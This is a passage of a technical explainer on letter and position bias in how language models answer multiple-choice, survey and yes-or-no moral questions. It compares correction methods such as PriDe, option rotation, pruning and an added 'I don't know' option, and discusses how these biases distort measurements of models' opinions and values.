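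PriDe corrects each order of the options separately, so the corrected answers can differ between orders. They would agree if PriDe's assumptions held exactly and it used the model's true option bias for each question. Ok and colleagues did not determine whether the remaining differences come from errors in estimating the bias, from bias that varies between questions, or from something else.

The reversal product also reduced rank changes because it kept answers stable. Two models can swap ranks between rotations only if some of their answers change between right and wrong. The reversal product is therefore more useful than PriDe alone for ranking models.

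The last column shows that a stable answer can still be wrong. A question counts as consistently wrong if the model chooses the same wrong option in every rotation. Before the correction, a question that the model answered correctly in two of four rotations earned half a point. If the product settles it on one option, it earns a full point or none. Of the questions whose answers stopped changing between rotations, about two in five settled on a wrong option, and in nine out of ten of those cases the model had already chosen that option most often. About 38% of the questions that settled on a wrong option had been wrong in every rotation beforehand, so for these the product only stopped the model from switching between wrong options.

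Dividing out the preference before taking the product gave the smallest gap between letters, but did not reduce rank changes further. Applying PriDe before batch calibration gained almost nothing over batch calibration alone, since both methods remove the same kind of preference.

### Pruning and training

Choi and colleagues looked for the bias inside the model. They shuffled each question's options and compared the model's internal representations when it answered correctly with those when it answered incorrectly. They estimated the bias as the difference between the two, averaged over 32 questions. They then zeroed the rows of the model's output layer that interact most with this difference. Zeroing 32 rows removed about 0.002% of a model's weights.

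Their other change adds "I don't know" to the list of options. The program ignores this option and picks the most probable of the original options. The idea came from survey research, where such an option can improve the data, and from the observation that models' letter preferences were stronger on questions they got wrong.

| Accuracy on ARC-Challenge | Original | Pruning | Added option | Both |
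|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% | 56.7% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9% | 46.8% | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 69.5% |

The 13-point gain for Llama 3 probably overstates the benefit of the correction. The same model scored 65.7% without any correction when the researchers let it write its answer and matched the text to the options. Much of the gain may therefore come from repairing a poor first-token score. The scoring rule could be part of the problem, because it added the raw scores of each letter's two forms, such as "A" and " A", which amounts to multiplying their probabilities instead of adding them.

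The effect of the extra option depends on its wording. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected selection of MMLU questions, adding "I don't know" raised Mistral's accuracy from 46.4% to 48.6%, but adding "I know the answer" lowered it to 9.7%.

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever order the options are in. Ok and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Jinquan Zheng and colleagues (not the group behind PriDe) that uses reinforcement learning on groups of reordered questions. It rewards an answer that matches the most frequent choice in its group, which directly targets the flip rate. On its own, such a reward could also reinforce a wrong answer that the model chooses often, so a tester should check accuracy and the share of consistently wrong answers after training.

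### Changing the format or the placement of the answers

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, chose the prompt format that spread each model's answers most evenly over the options. They tested each model on a validation set with all 32 combinations of four instructions, two cues ("The correct answer is (" and "Answer: (") and four sets of labels (capitals in order, small Roman numerals, numbers, and out-of-order capitals such as Q, K, E and U).

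They used this step to prepare a study of a different question and did not report how much bias it removed. An even spread of answers across the letters is a weak criterion by itself. A model that guesses at random would pass, and so would one whose answers flip often without favouring a letter. A tester who searches for a format this way should also compare accuracy and flip rates, and use separate questions for the final test.

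*SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) repositions the correct answers without changing the model. It sends the model many prompts without meaningful content and records which position the model picks. It then places correct answers more often in positions the model rarely picks, and tends to put the most similar wrong option far from the correct one.

Suppose a model picks A, B, C and D on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the empty prompts. If the tester places correct answers at each letter in proportion to 1 divided by these figures, the shares are 12%, 16%, 24% and 48%. A model that ignored the questions and followed its preferences would then correctly answer 4.8% of all questions at each letter, or 19.2% in total. An unbiased guesser would still get 25%. This placement prevents a model from gaining by favoring a letter that is often correct, but it puts a biased model at a disadvantage that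 grows with the strength of its bias.

In preliminary tests by Jeong and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0% to 53.3% when the correct answers appeared only in positions the model rarely chose. Placing the most similar wrong option away from the correct one made the model choose that wrong option less often and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Another of their preliminary results looks more like a scoring fault than evidence for their conclusion that the model had relied on shortcuts. Removing the labels left accuracy at 67.1%, and shuffling the options left it at 64.6%, but doing both reduced it to 23.8%. That is just below chance, which could happen if, for example, the answer key no longer matched the shuffled options.

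SCOPE also depends on the model's preference being the same for empty prompts and real questions. This may not always be true, since Llama 2 7B favoured different letters for film reviews and science questions.

### Models that reveal no probabilities

PriDe, batch calibration and the reversal product do not work directly with the many commercial models that return only text. The table assumes questions with four options.

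| Correction | Runs per question | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| PriDe or batch calibration, 5% sample | 1.15 | probabilities of the letters |
| Reversal product | 2 | probabilities of the letters |
| PriDe, then reversal product | about 2.1 | probabilities of the letters |
| Averaging over rotations | 4 | probabilities of the letters |
| Voting over rotations | 4 | written answers |
| Two-hop strategy | up to 2, after about 200 trial questions | written answers |
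| Added "I don't know" | 1 | written answers |
| Most balanced of 32 formats | 1, after 32 runs of a validation set | written answers |
| Pruning or training | 1, after preparing the model | the model's weights |

Voting over rotations of the options is the simplest method, and it also averages out some of the random variation between calls. Ok and colleagues found no clear positional skew in the three closed models they tested, so a method that only divides out a letter preference would have had little to correct there.

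Wei's two-hop strategy uses fewer calls. The tester first finds the letter the model chooses most often on trial questions. If the model answers a test question with any other letter, the program keeps that answer. If the model answers with its most frequent letter, the program uses its answer to the same question with the options in reverse order. On MMLU, the strategy raised the accuracy of all six models by 0.6 to 2.6 points when the option texts were reversed. On Winogrande, it lowered all six scores, by up to 5.8 points. With two options, a model that always answers A always ends up with the option that was originally at B, so the strategy can replace one bias with its opposite.

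The added option also works with written answers, but less reliably. It raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge and from 36.4% to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA, but lowered it from 52.1% to 51.7% on MMLU-Redux. The starting score on CommonsenseQA is suspiciously low, and the program matched replies to options by shared words, so part of that gain may come from replies being easier to match.

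A tester can also estimate the hidden probabilities by sampling. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo and used each letter's share of the answers as its probability in PriDe, which reduced the spread on MMLU from 5.5 to 2.8 points. Drawing this many samples is expensive, and a letter that never appears in the sample gets a probability of zero, which makes its geometric mean zero. Adding a small constant to every count avoids these zeros.

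### When a correction hides a fault

Whether to correct for option bias depends on what the score is for. Removing as much of the bias as possible makes sense when comparing what several models know. If the score is meant to predict how a product will behave, the test should use the model the same way the product does.

Suppose a company uses a model to sort customer messages into four categories, always listed in the same order, with one call per message. A test that votes over four rotations of the list would measure a system the company doesn't run. It would miss messages that the model puts into the first category only because that category is first. If the company builds the vote into its product, the corrected score becomes the relevant one, but each message then takes four calls.

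SCOPE moves the correct answers in the test but leaves the model unchanged, so the model's users still get the original bias. Pruning changes the model itself, so the new score applies only to the pruned version.

An uncorrected score can also understate how accurate a model is for users who read its written replies. Llama 3's first-token score was 52.3%, but its written replies were right 65.7% of the time.

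A tester who corrects the answers should publish the uncorrected accuracy and flip rate next to the corrected ones, and say which correction they used and how many times they ran each question. If the corrected accuracy is much higher, the difference is roughly how much accuracy a user would lose by asking each question once, with the options in one order.

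## Testing opinions, values and preferences, where no option is correct

An opinion survey has no answer key that could reveal option bias, so if a model chooses A because of the letter, the tester records that choice as the model's opinion.

Option bias can also change more answers when the questions are about values, because it mostly matters when the choice is close. Choices in moral dilemmas and survey questions are often close, because each option has reasons in its favor.

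A model's preference for a letter can look like a personality trait. Suppose a personality questionnaire always labels "agree strongly" as A. A model that tends to choose A will agree that it enjoys meeting new people and so score as outgoing, even though it would also agree that it prefers to be alone. The questionnaire can expose the preference for A only if it includes such opposite statements.

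### Forty-three models and a census survey

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found a preference for A in all 43 of their models, also examined the answers with the effect of option order removed. For each of the 25 census questions, they averaged each option's probability over all possible orders, or over a sample of orders when there were too many. They then calculated the entropy of each model's answers, scaled so that an even split gives 1 regardless of the number of options.

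The entropy of people's answers varies greatly from question to question. Americans divide almost evenly when the census asks for their sex, but most answer no when it asks whether they have given birth in the past year. After averaging, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, regardless of model size.

Instruction-tuned models gave answers that were further from an even split, but not consistently closer to the census figures. GPT-4's answers were the closest to those of the US population, yet they were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

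A model that splits its answers evenly can mislead studies of whose opinions it shares. Suppose a model gives two options 50% each, while one group of people splits 55 to 45 and another 90 to 10. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, is 0.007 bits for the first group and 0.74 for the second, so the model seems to share the first group's opinions. But it would be just as close to a group that splits 45 to 55, whose majority holds the opposite view.

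Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in 2023 that base models best matched people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic, and poorly matched people who were widowed or aged 65 and over. In the same survey data, the well-matched groups' answers were the closest to an even split within their demographic categories, and the poorly matched groups' answers were the furthest from one. The match may therefore depend on how evenly a group's answers are split rather than on whose writing the model learned from.

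A model that averages 50% on a two-option question may still have an opinion. Always answering A would also produce that average, because each option is labeled A half of the time. A strong label preference could therefore hide an opinion that another format would reveal. The models tested are also old, with GPT-4 and Llama 3 among the most recent.

### Reversed scales in the World Values Survey

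*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested nine instruction-tuned models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The options formed scales, such as "very important" to "not important at all", so the researchers reversed their order instead of shuffling them. They also tried ten other changes, including typing errors and paraphrases, and asked each model every version 25 times.

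All nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase was over 2,000%. Relative figures like this can be hard to interpret, since rises from 1% to 21% and from 4% to 84% are both increases of 2,000%.

The paper also leaves unclear how much of the effect came from the labels. In its description of the method, the numbers stay in place while the answers move, so "very important" changes from 1 to 5. In the appendix, each number moves with its answer, so "very important" is number 1 in both lists. Only the appendix's layout would show that the models preferred the last place regardless of its number.

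Larger models' answers changed less when the prompt changed. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often gave exactly the same distribution of answers on more than half of the questions, while Llama 3.2 1B did so on under 5% on average. Exact matches were rarer on longer scales. Reversing the scale and paraphrasing the question at the same time disrupted answers the most for eight of the nine models.

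Refusals and invalid replies can also leave few opinions to analyse. On questions about elections, Qwen2.5 7B gave no usable answer 91.3% of the time, even with the original wording.

### Separating the word "no" from a negative verdict

A model may answer "no" to a moral question because it rejects the action, favours the word "no", or chooses the last option in "yes or no". Huang (2026) separated these explanations in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million answers that ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave to 20 moral dilemmas in the summer of 2026.

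The experiment uses pairs of questions that differ in one word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of an action, the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. A consistent model answers yes to one and no to the other, so half of its answers are yes. The pull towards either word is then

yes-no pull = 2 × share of yes answers − 1

A model scores 0 if it answers consistently or at random, −1 if it always says no, and +1 if it always says yes.

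Huang presented the answer words in both orders, "yes or no" and "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Changing the order doesn't affect a bias towards the word "no", but it reverses a bias towards whichever word comes last. The average of the two scores therefore measures the effect of the word, and half their difference measures the effect of position.

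Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.908 with "yes or no", meaning it answered yes about 5% of the time, and −0.484 with "no or yes".

word: (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696

position: (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

This doesn't separate the word from the verdict, because "yes" always means agreement. Huang therefore had the models answer another set of prompts with letters, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied which letter meant yes, which answer came first, and whether the question said "approve" or "oppose". If a model still tends to agree with both the "approve" and "oppose" questions, neither the letter nor the answer's position can explain it. Huang calls this preference for the affirmative verdict "verdict attachment".

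The table shows the results without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", the last place or the negative verdict.

| | Total yes-no pull | From the word | From the position | Verdict, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
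| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Gemini models, tested only with reasoning, had totals within 0.03 of zero.

The first four Claude models favoured the word "no" and the option listed last, but hardly tended to reject what the question proposed. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are the least certain, because it gave readable answers to every prompt in only 43% of its sets of matching yes-or-no prompts.

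GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. A tester who compared only its answers to the "approve" and "oppose" questions would find almost no bias, but with letters it gave the affirmative verdict 71% of the time.

Luna's result depends on how the tester reverses the question. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of changing one verb, the verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer clearly different from zero. A pull of −0.29 towards the word "no" also appeared, where there had been almost none. "Approve" and "oppose" may not be exact opposites for a model, so a test that uses only one pair of verbs can give misleading results.

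### Other labels and more reasoning

Huang found that letters were not neutral substitutes for "yes" and "no". Sonnet 4.5 favoured B over A, with a pull of −0.40, and 2 over 1 (−0.23). Opus 5 also favoured B over A (−0.32) but showed no pull towards either 1 or 2. The pull was generally stronger when the labels were more like real words for yes and no, reaching −0.60 for Sonnet 4.5 with "I do" and "I do not".

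Reasoning reduced the largest biases but did not help every model.

| Total yes-no pull | No reasoning | Most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 |

Some changes don't show in the totals. In Sonnet 4.6, the position preference almost disappeared while the pull towards the word "no" stayed about the same. Luna's total hardly changed, although its verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.22.

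Testers who turn reasoning on should check that the model uses it. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven of them.

### Earlier claims about moral judgement

Huang's results suggest a new reading of a finding in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Most of the models tested leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could flip their advice. Human participants did not show this bias, and a comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that it came from fine-tuning.

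For the Claude models with the largest effects, Huang's experiment suggests a bias toward a word and a position in the prompt, rather than a tendency to disapprove of more actions after fine-tuning.

Whatever the cause, users who reword a yes-or-no question may still get different advice, as the original study found. 404 Media quotes Cheung comparing this to a friend who gives inconsistent advice. Huang also reproduced the effect. With questions fully reworded in the style of the original study, the pull towards "no" grew to −0.94 in Haiku 4.5 and −0.96 in Sonnet 4.5. The analysis of "yes" and "no" doesn't overturn Cheung and colleagues' separate finding that models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

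In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' answers. They concluded that the claims of earlier studies of models' morals no longer held, because the way those studies presented the options had confounded their results.

### A model that picks the first option 80% of the time

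Researchers usually cancel a position preference by asking a two-option question in both orders and averaging the answers. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) did this in *AI AI Bias* when they tested whether models prefer products described by an AI to the same products described by a person.

Suppose a model makes 100 comparisons between an AI's description and another description, with the AI's text first in half of them. The model picks the first description 80 times, and 18 of its other 20 picks are the AI's text.

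| | Picks the AI's text | Picks the person's text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's text first | 48 | 2 |
| AI's text second | 18 | 32 |
| Both orders | 66 | 34 |

With only one order, the tester would have measured a preference for the AI's text of either 96% or 36%. Averaging gives 66% and so recovers the direction of the preference, but it doesn't recover its strength. That depends on how position affects the choice, and there are at least two plausible accounts:

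- The model may ignore the content in 60% of comparisons and pick whatever comes first. In the other 40%, it would then pick the AI's text 90% of the time, since 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 90% = 66%.
- Position may multiply the odds by the same factor in every comparison. The odds of picking the AI's text are 48 to 2 when it comes first and 18 to 32 when it comes second. Their geometric mean is about 3.7 to 1, which corresponds to a preference of 79%.

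Laurito and colleagues give a similar example but arrive at 58%, from 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%. This assumes that the model ignores the content in 80% of comparisons and picks the first option. But it would also pick the first option in half of the remaining 20%, so it would pick the first option 90% of the time, not 80%.

A strong position preference also limits the range of the average. If a model picks the first option 80% of the time, its results in the two orders must differ by 60 percentage points, so the average must be between 30% and 70%. In the product experiment, Llama 3 70B picked the first description 83% of the time, so the average can be at most 67%. The paper also reports that this model preferred GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, so the two figures can't describe the same set of comparisons. A tester should calculate the position preference and the average from the same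 answers.

The preferred position can also change with the task. Llama 3 8B picked the first product description 63% of the time but the first abstract of a scientific paper only 17% of the time.

### A weak preference or none

If a model's answer changes with the label or the order, its preference may be weak or absent. If the model picks an option 96% of the time in one order and 36% in the other, the option's content has some influence. If the figures are 80% and 20%, the test gives no evidence of a preference, although a strong position bias may be hiding one.

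Huang describes the relationship with a formula:

P(option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = (stance ± pull) / width

The stance is how strongly the model favours the option because of its content. The pull is the effect of the format, which helps the option in one version of the question and hurts it in the other. The width determines how sharply the model's choices change with the stance and the pull. The table uses an invented pull of 0.3 and a width of 0.2.

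| Stance | Format helps | Format hurts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference) | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 0.3 (weak) | 95% | 50% | 73% |
| 0.6 (stronger) | 99% | 82% | 90% |

As on knowledge tests, a bias of the same size changes far more answers when the model is undecided, so a model can look unbiased because it already had clear preferences on the questions asked. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three of 18 dilemmas, so its small yes-no bias is weak evidence that its answers are stable. GPT-5.4 mini was close to undecided on 17, and its bias without reasoning was still near zero.

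A tester can find out whether a model has a preference by asking without offering options. Huang had the models rate how acceptable each course of action was, using 24 versions of the question. In another test, the models described in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified the decisions. The models chose one course of action in 97.5% of these replies, and the two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of those they both judged. The decisions matched the ratings well, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas.

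A model whose "yes" or "no" depends on the wording can still have a fairly stable view. We can reasonably say it has a preference if it chooses one option more often than chance would explain, averaged over both orders, and also favors that option in a format without labels. If neither condition holds, the answer to the original question shows little about the model's values.

### Which orders to use and when to keep the original

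Many recent value tests vary the order of the options. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) tested whether adding comments about values to a model's early training text changes its later choices. In one of its two-option dilemmas, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report or hide them. The researchers shuffled the order of the options. They compared the options' probabilities because a model might refuse to choose.

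Shuffling stops a position preference from consistently favouring one value. It also moves the results towards an even split, so a model with a strong position preference may appear to have weaker values than it does. Presenting every dilemma in both orders would show how large this effect is. With four courses of action, the four cyclic rotations would also show this.

Scales need different treatment, because shuffling the points from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly" breaks up the sequence that makes them easy to understand. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) tested shuffling on a task where a model reads an argument and identifies the writer's position on a five-point scale. Averaging over five shuffled orders did not substantially improve GPT-4o mini's results. Presenting a scale only forwards and backwards is usually better.

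Reversing a scale leaves its middle point in the same place, so a preference for the middle of the list can still look like a neutral opinion. Asking the question without the neutral option as well helps check for this. In the World Values Survey experiment, three of the larger models moved towards the centre when a middle option was available. "Don't know" should stay at the end of both the original and reversed scales. Rupprecht and colleagues moved it to the top when they reversed the scale, so they changed its position and the order of the scale at the same time.

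Keeping the original order can also make sense when the aim is to compare models with people who saw only that order. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions and options as the human participants, and explored the models' biases in supplementary tests. If a model's answers change in such tests, the format may explain why they differ from people's answers.

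| Question | Versions to ask | What can remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| two courses of action | both orders | the strength of the preference |
| four courses of action | four rotations | effects of which options are next to each other |
| scale from "agree" to "disagree" | forwards and backwards, with "don't know" last | a preference for the middle |
| yes or no | "approve" and "oppose", each with both orders of the answer words | a preference for the affirmative verdict |

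A tester who repeats a survey should rerun some of the old prompts, because a model's biases can change while its name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, one measure of Sonnet 4.6's position preference roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09. The model's bias towards "no" on the same prompts stayed at −0.27.
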